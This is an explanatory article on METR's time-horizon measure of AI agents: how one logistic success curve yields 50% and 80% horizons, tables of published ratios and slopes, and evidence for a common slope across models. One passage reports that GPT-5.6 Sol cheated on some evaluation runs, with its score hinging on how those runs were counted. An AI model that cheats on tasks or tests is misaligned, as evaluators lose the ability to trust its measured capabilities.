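# The slope of AI success curves and the gap between 50% and 80% time horizons

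## How one success curve yields a 50% and an 80% time horizon

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person two hours. Its 80% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time, which is shorter because models fail more often as tasks get longer. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons against release dates has circulated widely since.

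METR derives each model's 50% and 80% time horizons from the same success curve, and the steepness of that curve fixes the ratio between them. If successive models have equally steep curves, the two horizons grow at the same rate. If newer models have flatter curves, the 80% horizon grows more slowly, and a forecast based on the 50% horizon predicts reliable performance on long tasks too early. Researchers disagree about which has happened, and some think the data cannot settle it.

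### Tasks, human times and repeated runs

For the original measurements in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a suite of mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. One, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. The last seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from a suite called RE-Bench.

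In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, calling the old version Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0) and the new one Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The strongest models soon became too capable for the larger suite to measure well, too. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. It adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

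METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a human professional. It pays people with about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. A researcher estimates the time if there is no usable attempt. The professionals start without prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

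The regression then treats these times as exact, although they are not. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis without that assumption. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

Time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Models usually finish much faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The horizon is also not the longest task a model can manage, although a line in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way. OpenAI's o3, with a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, completed several tasks that take people more than four hours.

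The model attempts each task inside software that gives it tools. METR made about eight runs per task for the original paper and now makes six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Each model's results form a plot with one point per task, where the horizontal axis is the time humans take and the vertical axis is the share of successful runs.

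### The logistic curve

A straight line through such points would, if extended far enough, predict a success rate above 100% or below zero. The usual remedy is to work with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds are 4 for an 80% chance of success, 1 for a 50% chance and 1/4 for a 20% chance. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds or logit, has no upper or lower limit. It is 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about −1.39 at 20%.

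METR's model assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the human time of a task and p the model's probability of success on it. The regression has to find the other two numbers, h and β, for each model. When t equals h the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the log-odds fall as tasks get longer, and a smaller β makes a flatter curve. Removing the logarithms gives the same relation in terms of p:

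p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Plotted against human time on a logarithmic axis, this is a downward-sloping S-curve. It starts just under 100% for tasks of a few seconds, is steepest at h, and levels out towards zero for tasks much longer than h. For a model with h at two hours and β at 0.87, the curve gives a success rate of 98% on one-minute tasks, 77% on half-hour tasks, 50% at two hours, 35% at four hours and 14% at sixteen. If β is 0.58 instead and h stays the same, the curve is flatter. Success on one-minute tasks drops to 94%, while success on sixteen-hour tasks rises to 23%. For the same h, a model with a flatter curve is therefore weaker on short tasks and stronger on long ones.

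For each model, METR fits the curve by choosing the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, a group of similar tasks such as crosswords of different sizes. Until 3 March 2026, the fit also mistakenly penalized large values of β. According to METR's account of the correction, the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. It generally lowered the 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

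The straight line is an assumption about how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) allowed this relation to curve and found it nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. They estimate that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

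### From the curve to any horizon

The horizon at any probability p is the human time at which the curve passes through p. Solving the formula for t gives

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At p = 80%, (1 − p)/p is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β), and dividing the 50% horizon by it leaves

horizon ratio = 4^(1/β)

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 4^(1/β), where 4 is the odds of success at 80% and β is the slope. The horizon h cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the slope. When β is 1, the odds of success are inversely proportional to human time, so a task one quarter as long has odds four times as good, and the ratio is exactly 4. A β below 1 gives a ratio above 4. Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which on this formula means a β between about 0.77 and 1.

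The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the two horizons are not independent findings. A main author of the original paper, writing for METR (2026), notes an odd result: a model that improves on tasks it used to pass only a fifth of the time can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The extra successes on long tasks raise the right-hand end of the S, which flattens the best-fitting curve and lowers its left-hand end, even if the model does as well as before on short tasks. The author would prefer a more flexible curve for measuring higher success rates, but says there are too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

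The formula also gives a horizon at any other success rate, whether or not there is data to support it. For the two-hour model with β = 0.87, it gives about 24 minutes at 80%, between nine and ten minutes at 90%, and roughly 36 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than TH1.1 contains in total.

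### Two units for the same slope

Published slopes come in two units, often under the same letter. In the formulas above, β is the fall in log-odds for each unit of the natural logarithm of human time, that is, each time the task gets about 2.72 times longer. Other sources give the fall for each doubling of human time. That number, written b here, is smaller by a factor of ln 2, or about 0.69:

b = β × 0.693

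A β of 0.87 and a b of 0.60 thus describe one and the same curve.

METR's publications use different units for β. METR's general formula for the horizon at p holds only if β is the slope per natural-log unit of task length. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averages roughly 0.6 on the original suite, but that is a slope per doubling. The post sets aside benchmarks where most models have β below 0.25, which it describes as failure odds rising less than 1.28-fold per doubling of task length. That matches a slope per doubling, because e^0.25 is 1.28. If 0.25 were the slope per natural-log unit, the factor would be 2^0.25, or 1.19.

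The mistake is costly because the slope sits in an exponent. Anyone who puts 0.6 into 4^(1/β) as it stands gets a horizon ratio of 10, twice the correct 5. People who work closely with the data slip as well. In the comments on *how to game the metr plot*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader recomputed the slope of METR's data, then had to correct the figures because the first ones were per factor of e and the paper's were per doubling. (Those were slopes of a straight line through the raw success rates, about −0.07 per doubling, which is a different quantity again from the logistic β.)

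This table converts one unit to the other and shows what each slope implies. The last column assumes a model with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Slope per doubling, b | Slope per natural-log unit, β | Failure odds multiply per doubling of human time by | Horizon ratio, 4^(1/β) | 80% horizon if the 50% horizon is 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.15 | 2.23 | 3.3 | 36 min |
| 0.69 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 30 min |
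| 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.82 | 5.0 | 24 min |
| 0.58 | 0.84 | 1.79 | 5.2 | 23 min |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.65 | 6.8 | 18 min |
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.49 | 11.0 | 11 min |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.28 | 47 | 2.6 min |

The first two columns both contain 0.58, but it gives a ratio of about 5 as a slope per doubling and about 11 as a slope per natural-log unit. The ratio also rises faster as the curve flattens. Lowering b from 0.60 to 0.50 raises it by about 2, and lowering b from 0.50 to 0.40 raises it by more than 4.

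### Why a drifting slope splits the growth rates

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so it helps to count in doublings, which means taking logarithms to base 2. Since the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, the horizon ratio becomes a subtraction:

log2(80% horizon) = log2(50% horizon) − 2/β

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the 80% line runs 2/β doublings below the 50% line. If β is the same for every model, the two lines are parallel and both horizons double in the same time. The original data from Kwa and colleagues fit this pattern, with doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, a difference within the margin of error. For the same reason, METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

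If β falls over time, 2/β grows, and the 80% line drops further behind the 50% line. METR's data show some sign of this. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, another LessWrong post, fits a line to the slopes against time and finds them getting flatter, though it calls the trend noisy.

Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every four months, or three times in a year, while b falls from 0.58 to 0.40 over that year. Then β falls from 0.84 to 0.58, and the gap 2/β widens from 2.39 doublings to 3.47. Because the gap widens by 1.08 doublings, the 80% horizon doubles only 3 − 1.08 = 1.92 times, or about once every 6.2 months. If the 50% horizon starts the year at two hours, it ends at sixteen, while the 80% horizon goes from 23 minutes to 87. If b had stayed at 0.58, the 80% horizon would have reached about three hours.

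The loss is larger at higher success rates. The 2 in the formula is the base-2 logarithm of the odds at 80%, which are 4. At 90% the odds are 9, so the 2 becomes about 3.2. In the same example, the 90% horizon gains only 1.3 doublings in the year and takes more than nine months to double. The 99% horizon shrinks by about a third, even though the 50% horizon grows eightfold. Below 50% the effect reverses, and the 20% horizon gains about 4.1 doublings. These results assume a logistic curve, and other curves can give different answers in the tails.

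If the slope again starts at b = 0.58 and the 50% horizon still gains three doublings, b would have to fall to about 0.26 within the year to stop the 80% horizon from growing. That is close to 0.25, the value at which METR considers the link between human time and success too weak for a time horizon to mean much.

The 50% and 80% horizons grow at different rates when the slope changes from one model to the next, whatever its level. If every model had b = 0.40, the 80% horizon would always be one-eleventh as long as the 50% horizon, and both would double at the same rate. If the slope fell for one year and then held steady, the 80% horizon would grow more slowly than the 50% horizon during that year, then match its growth rate again while staying about one doubling further behind than before. A wide gap for one new model is therefore weak evidence about growth rates, which depend on how the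 slopes of successive models compare.

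## Slopes and ratios measured on METR's software tasks

A model's 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, so its slope can be calculated from them as β = ln 4 / ln(horizon ratio). A ratio of 8 gives a β of 0.67. METR's published horizons give ratios from 3.5 to 10.6, which correspond to slopes from 1.11 down to 0.59. Most models have ratios between 4 and 7, but the series is widely scattered. Models released in the same month can have ratios that differ by a factor of two, while GPT-4 from March 2023 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025 have nearly the same ratio.

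The published figures do not all use the same tasks or the same fit. METR measured models released up to November 2025 on TH1.0. In January 2026 it moved to the larger TH1.1 and re-ran some of the older models on it. Until 3 March 2026 its fit also included the mistaken penalty on steep curves, so the curves fitted before then are slightly too flat.

METR's listing also rounds most horizons to whole minutes, so an 80% horizon of "1 minute" could be anything from 30 to 90 seconds, which leaves the ratio uncertain by a factor of three. The tables leave out models whose ratio could shift by more than about a tenth from rounding alone, unless a more precise figure exists. For fourteen TH1.0 models, the more precise ratios come from a commenter under the LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, who calculated them to two decimals. All fourteen are consistent with METR's rounded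 horizons.

### The original suite

OpenAI makes the GPT and o-series models in this table, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. All the figures are from TH1.0 and predate the correction.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Horizon ratio | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 s | 10 s | 3.5 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5 min | 1 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 9 min | 1 min | 5.9 | 0.78 |
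| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 7 min | 2 min | 4.3 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 min | 2 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 22 min | 5 min | 4.8 | 0.89 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 41 min | 6 min | 6.8 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 min | 15 min | 3.7 | 1.05 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 21 min | 4.4 | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 1 h 19 min | 16 min | 4.9 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 21 min | 4.1 | 0.98 |
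| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 min | 4 min | 8.5 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Jun 2025 | 40 min | 9 min | 4.4 | 0.93 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 1 h 49 min | 15 min | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 27 min | 5.2 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 45 min | 7 min | 6.4 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 2 h 2 min | 21 min | 5.8 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.6 | 0.59 |
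| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 2 h 53 min | 32 min | 5.4 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 58 min | 12 min | 4.8 | 0.88 |

Thirteen of the twenty ratios lie between 4 and 6, the range that Kwa and colleagues reported, and the median is 5.3. The remaining variation has little to do with release order. The ratio drops from 6.8 for o1 to 3.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months later. For two models released in May 2025, it is 4.1 (Claude Opus 4) and 8.5 (DeepSeek-R1-0528).

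Claude Opus 4.5 is the largest outlier, and researchers disagree about how to interpret its results. Its 50% horizon is about two hours longer than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, but its 80% horizon is five minutes shorter. Its 80% horizon equals that of GPT-5, which came out three months earlier and has a 50% horizon half as long.

Small revisions to the horizons also change the ratio. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, records METR's horizons for GPT-5 at its release as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. METR's later listing gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a ratio of 5.2. A difference of a few tenths between two models is therefore not meaningful.

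### The enlarged suite

The TH1.1 figures come from two versions of the fit. The 50% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 match to the minute those METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026, so they still contain the penalty. For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added in February, also before the correction, the table gives the figures METR first published. The values for Claude Opus 4.6 are corrected.

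| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Horizon ratio | β | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 min | 37 s | 5.7 | 0.80 | before correction |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 3.6 min | 34 s | 6.4 | 0.75 | before correction |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 min | 57 s | 6.3 | 0.75 | before correction |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 38 min | 6 min | 6.3 | 0.75 | before correction |
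| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 h | 10 min | 6.0 | 0.77 | before correction |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 5.0 | 0.86 | before correction |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 17 min | 5.9 | 0.78 | before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 19 min | 5.3 | 0.83 | before correction |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 6.7 | 0.73 | before correction |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 3 h 57 min | 43 min | 5.5 | 0.81 | before correction |
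| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 3 h 57 min | 41 min | 5.8 | 0.79 | before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 | 0.68 | before correction |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7.2 | 0.70 | before correction |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min | 8.3 | 0.66 | before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 0.60 | corrected |
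| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mar 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 | 1.02 | corrected |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 | 0.75 | corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 | at most 0.84 | corrected |

Because of the penalty, the uncorrected ratios for recent models are somewhat too high, and the table understates how far Opus 4.6 lies above them.

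The correction cannot explain the scatter, because the four corrected models vary just as much. Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview all came out between February and April 2026, and METR measured them on the same suite with the same fit, yet their ratios range from 3.9 to 10.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 have 50% horizons eight minutes apart, but Gemini's 80% horizon is two thirds longer than GPT-5.4's.

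Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Their fitted curves cross at tasks of about two hours, with Gemini ahead on shorter tasks and Opus ahead on longer ones. On half-hour tasks, the fit gives Gemini a 92% chance of success and Opus 87%. On 16-hour tasks, it gives Gemini 26% and Opus 46%.

The series also lacks time horizons for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and METR warns against treating its measurements as a complete record of the most capable models. A run of three or four consecutive entries may therefore skip releases that would have broken the pattern.

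### The same models on both suites

Ten models appear in both tables, and eight of them have a higher ratio on TH1.1, which means a flatter curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from 3.7 to 6.0, Claude Opus 4 from 4.1 to 5.9 and GPT-5 from 5.2 to 6.7. The two exceptions are o1, whose change is within rounding error, and Claude Opus 4.5, which falls from 10.6 to 7.6. All ten pairs of ratios predate the correction, so the penalty affects both ratios in each pair.

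Changing the suite therefore shifts a typical model's ratio by about as much as most models differ from one another. A series with early points from TH1.0 and late points from TH1.1 would show flattening even if no model had changed.

Between the versions, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It also switched from Vivaria, its own software for running the models, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the task and software changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. The 50% horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 for o3 and rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR attributes most of the change in horizons between the versions to the tasks and random noise.

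The longer tasks in TH1.1 may flatten the curves because most of their lengths are estimates. TH1.0 had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on six of them. TH1.1 has 31 such tasks, but METR has timings for only five and relies on researchers' estimates for the other 26. Alexander Barry, who examined the fit for METR (2026), found that four in five of these estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true time, compared with a factor of 3 for a single timed attempt. Such errors make some hard tasks seem too short and some easy ones too long, which weakens the measured link between time and success. Barry expects this to lower the 80% horizons and, for the strongest models, to raise the 50% horizons. Nobody has shown how much of the difference between the suites these errors explain.

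Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, independently refitted METR's public run-by-run data and found the same shift between the suites, but at a different level. Zhao used no penalty in the fit and mainly wanted to test an argument about repeated runs of the same task. Zhao dropped runs with fatal errors, kept only tasks that a model attempted at least twice, and required at least 60 such tasks per model.

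In that refit, β is above 1, which means a ratio below 4, for 15 of 32 models on TH1.0, including o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11). On TH1.1, it is above 1 for only one of 20 models, Gemini 3 Pro (1.01). The next table compares the four models that have both METR figures and refit results on both suites.

| Model | METR, TH1.0 | METR, TH1.1 | Zhao, TH1.0 | Zhao, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
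| GPT-5 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.4 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

Zhao's ratios are all lower than METR's, as one would expect without the penalty, and all four rise from TH1.0 to TH1.1. The two fits differ most on Opus 4.5 on TH1.0. METR's fit gives it the flattest curve of any model on that suite and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, while Zhao's gives it a typical ratio of 4.0 and a 50% horizon of 132 minutes.

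Removing a small penalty is unlikely to account for all of that, so the choice of runs and tasks probably matters too. The difference can also go the other way. For GPT-5.2 on TH1.1, the refit gives a 50% horizon of 17 hours, compared with METR's 6.5 hours. Zhao gives no interval for β, so the count of 15 out of 32 is based on best estimates, many of which may be close to 1.

The newest models in the refit have high ratios of 7.4 (GPT-5.3-Codex), 8.0 (GPT-5.2) and 9.8 (Opus 4.6). The Opus 4.6 ratio is close to METR's corrected value of 10.3, so its high value does not come from one particular way of fitting the curve, although both fits use the same few long tasks.

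### Thin coverage above 16 hours

A slope is easiest to estimate when there are tasks on both sides of a model's 50% horizon. GPT-4 had a horizon of a few minutes, so plenty of tasks were too hard for it, but almost none are too hard for the strongest models of 2026. Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, only a handful of tasks fall on the lower half of the S-curve, and most of their completion times are estimates.

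The results for Opus 4.6 show how much those few tasks affect the estimates. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench research problems. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Barry considers the scores legitimate, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. When Barry left the public tasks out, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 51 minutes on the remaining tasks, which gives a ratio of 8.4, compared with 10.3 on the full suite.

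METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the task suite is nearly saturated and human completion times are more often guessed for the long tasks.

For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio is only a lower bound. METR says the model's 50% horizon is probably at least 16 hours, with a reported interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and puts its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Dividing 16 hours by 3 hours 6 minutes gives 5.2. With the 80% horizon held fixed, the ends of the interval give ratios of 2.7 and 17.7. This calculation is crude, since the two horizons move together when the fit changes, but the resulting range includes every ratio in both tables. The 80% horizon is much better supported by data than the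 50% horizon, because the suite still has both shorter and longer tasks around it.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reported a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The larger figure is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the tasks tested. METR did not report an 80% horizon with the 11.3-hour figure, so there is no ratio for Sol.

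*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports on the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. It cites the news site The Information for the claim that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same account, the length of feasible tasks is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is well beyond anything in TH1.1, but calculating a slope requires two horizons from the same curve, and this is only one.

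### The slope of METR's human baseliners

METR also paid professionals to attempt the tasks and recorded how often they succeeded. A logistic curve fits their results too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives the human slope as 0.38 per doubling, or a β of 0.55, and the human 50% horizon as 98 minutes. This slope implies a horizon ratio of about 12.5, which puts the 80% horizon at just under eight minutes. The human curve is flatter than that of any model in the two tables. The closest is Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.0, with a slope of 0.40 per doubling according to the same post, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

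GPT-5's TH1.0 horizons are longer than the professionals' at both standard success rates, with 138 minutes against 98 at 50% and 27 minutes against 8 at 80%. The human curve is flatter, so it is above GPT-5's for tasks longer than about four and a half hours. On 16-hour tasks, the predicted success rate is 22% for humans and about 16% for GPT-5.

METR gives these human success rates little weight because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. When people give up on long tasks, the right-hand end of the curve drops and the curve gets steeper, so better-motivated professionals would probably have an even flatter one. In the post's hypothetical example, people succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks and do as well as before on one-minute tasks. That implies a slope of about 0.25 per doubling and a horizon ratio of about 44, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of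 around 22 minutes. A slope that low is at the edge of what METR accepts as a meaningful link between human time and success.

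## The case that the slope is about the same for every model

The scatter in the published slopes may be only noise around one common value. If so, models differ in how long a task they can handle but not in how quickly their success falls off as tasks get longer, and every model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR leans this way, and calls the 50% and 80% trends "very similar" in its answers to common questions. When it estimates time horizons from other benchmarks, it gives every model the average slope from METR's own suite, about 0.6 per doubling, because many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is not enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope.

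If all models had the same slope, a model's 50% horizon would determine its horizons at other success rates. At b = 0.58, the 90% horizon would always be about 1/14 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/240.

### Growth rates at the two levels

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizons of frontier models released from 2019 to 2025 doubled every 207 days at 50% success (95% interval 166 to 240) and every 204 days at 80%. About 2,250 days separate GPT-2 (February 2019) from o3 (April 2025), enough for 10.9 doublings at 50% and 11.0 at 80%. The gap between the two trend lines therefore narrowed by about 0.16 doublings, and the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell by about a tenth in six years. Any drift in the slope over that period was towards slightly steeper curves.

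For the enlarged suite, METR published doubling times only at the 50% level. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) compares doubling times at the 50% and 80% levels, using 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025. Gulyas fitted the data twice, once with METR's logistic curve and once with isotonic regression, which assumes only that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer.

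| Analysis | Models released | Doubling time at 50% | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, TH1.0 | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 204 days |
| METR, TH1.0 | from 2019 | 196 days | not given |
| METR, TH1.1 with older models from TH1.0 | from 2019 | 197 days | not given |
| METR, TH1.0 | from 2023 | 165 days | not given |
| METR, TH1.1 | from 2023 | 131 days | not given |
| METR, TH1.0 | from 2024 | 109 days | not given |
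| METR, TH1.1 | from 2024 | 89 days | not given |
| Gulyas, logistic | 2023–2025 | 121 days | 121 days |
| Gulyas, isotonic | 2023–2025 | 130 days | 111 days |

The growth rate of time horizons depends heavily on the period and the task suite, but the logistic fits give nearly the same rate for the 50% and 80% horizons. In the isotonic fit, the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon, whereas flattening curves would make it grow more slowly. That result deserves little weight because isotonic horizons are erratic. In that fit, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 19 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

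METR's later measurements also partly support this view. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the published 80% horizon grew about 300-fold, from 37 seconds to just over three hours. The 50% horizon grew at least 270-fold, and possibly much more, because METR has only a lower bound on the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview.

### Predicting tasks the fit has not seen

Similar growth rates show that the slope has not drifted much on average, but individual models could still have different slopes. In an analysis for METR in March 2026, Barry compared the standard fit with eleven alternatives, including one that uses a single slope for all models and lets only their 50% horizons differ.

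A more flexible curve nearly always fits the data it was fitted to better, so Barry compared the methods on data that the fit had not used:

1. Take one model and one task family, and remove all of that model's attempts at tasks in the family.
2. Fit the curve to the remaining data.
3. Use the curve to predict the model's success rate on each removed task.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual results, and repeat for every model and every family.

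Barry removed whole families because tasks within a family resemble one another. If a model's results on one crossword stayed in the data, they would help predict its results on another.

Barry scored the predictions by squared error and by likelihood. Squared error is the squared difference between the predicted and observed success rates, so a prediction of 90% for a task that the model passes half the time has an error of 0.16. The likelihood score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the observed outcome, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The single-slope fit scored best on both measures. Barry concluded that estimating a slope for each model adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

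METR's faulty penalty had pulled every model's slope towards zero, which made no sense. This led Barry to try pulling each slope towards the average of all models instead, and predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. An infinitely strong pull gives every model the same slope. This is better evidence for a common slope than the ranking of the methods, because if slopes really differed, a moderate pull should have done best, by removing much of the noise while keeping some of the real differences.

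The horizons that Barry reports for the single-slope fit imply a common ratio of about 5.2, or b of about 0.58. Using a single slope changes the horizons most for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to roughly 8 hours 20 minutes, while its 80% horizon rises from 1 hour 10 minutes to about 1 hour 35 minutes.

Another of Barry's calculations suggests that the flat curve of Opus 4.6 is partly an artefact. Barry added artificial noise to the human times and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without noise. This correction lowers the model's own 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes, so the ratio falls from 10.3 to 6.0. Without the public tasks it falls to 5.2, the common value. Barry stresses that the correction is very uncertain and could be anything from no change to a 60% cut in the 50% horizon.

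### The replication

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison in October 2026 using METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from curves fitted to the other four.

Nguyen and Fithian held out each family for all models at once, which fixes a small weakness in Barry's test. As Barry describes it, the test removes only the tested model's attempts at the held-out family. Other models' attempts at the same tasks still help set the common slope, whereas a separate slope uses only the model's own runs. Models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 according to Kwa and colleagues, so this could have favoured the common slope slightly.

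Nguyen and Fithian used four scores. Two were Barry's, squared error and likelihood. The other two judge the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalizing every failure on a task shorter than the horizon and every success on a longer one. For the 80% horizon, the penalty for a failure is four times the penalty for a success. They calculated each score with three weightings, which count every task equally, count every family equally, or lie in between. The common slope did better on eleven of the twelve resulting scores. The exception was the score for the 50% horizon with every task counted equally.

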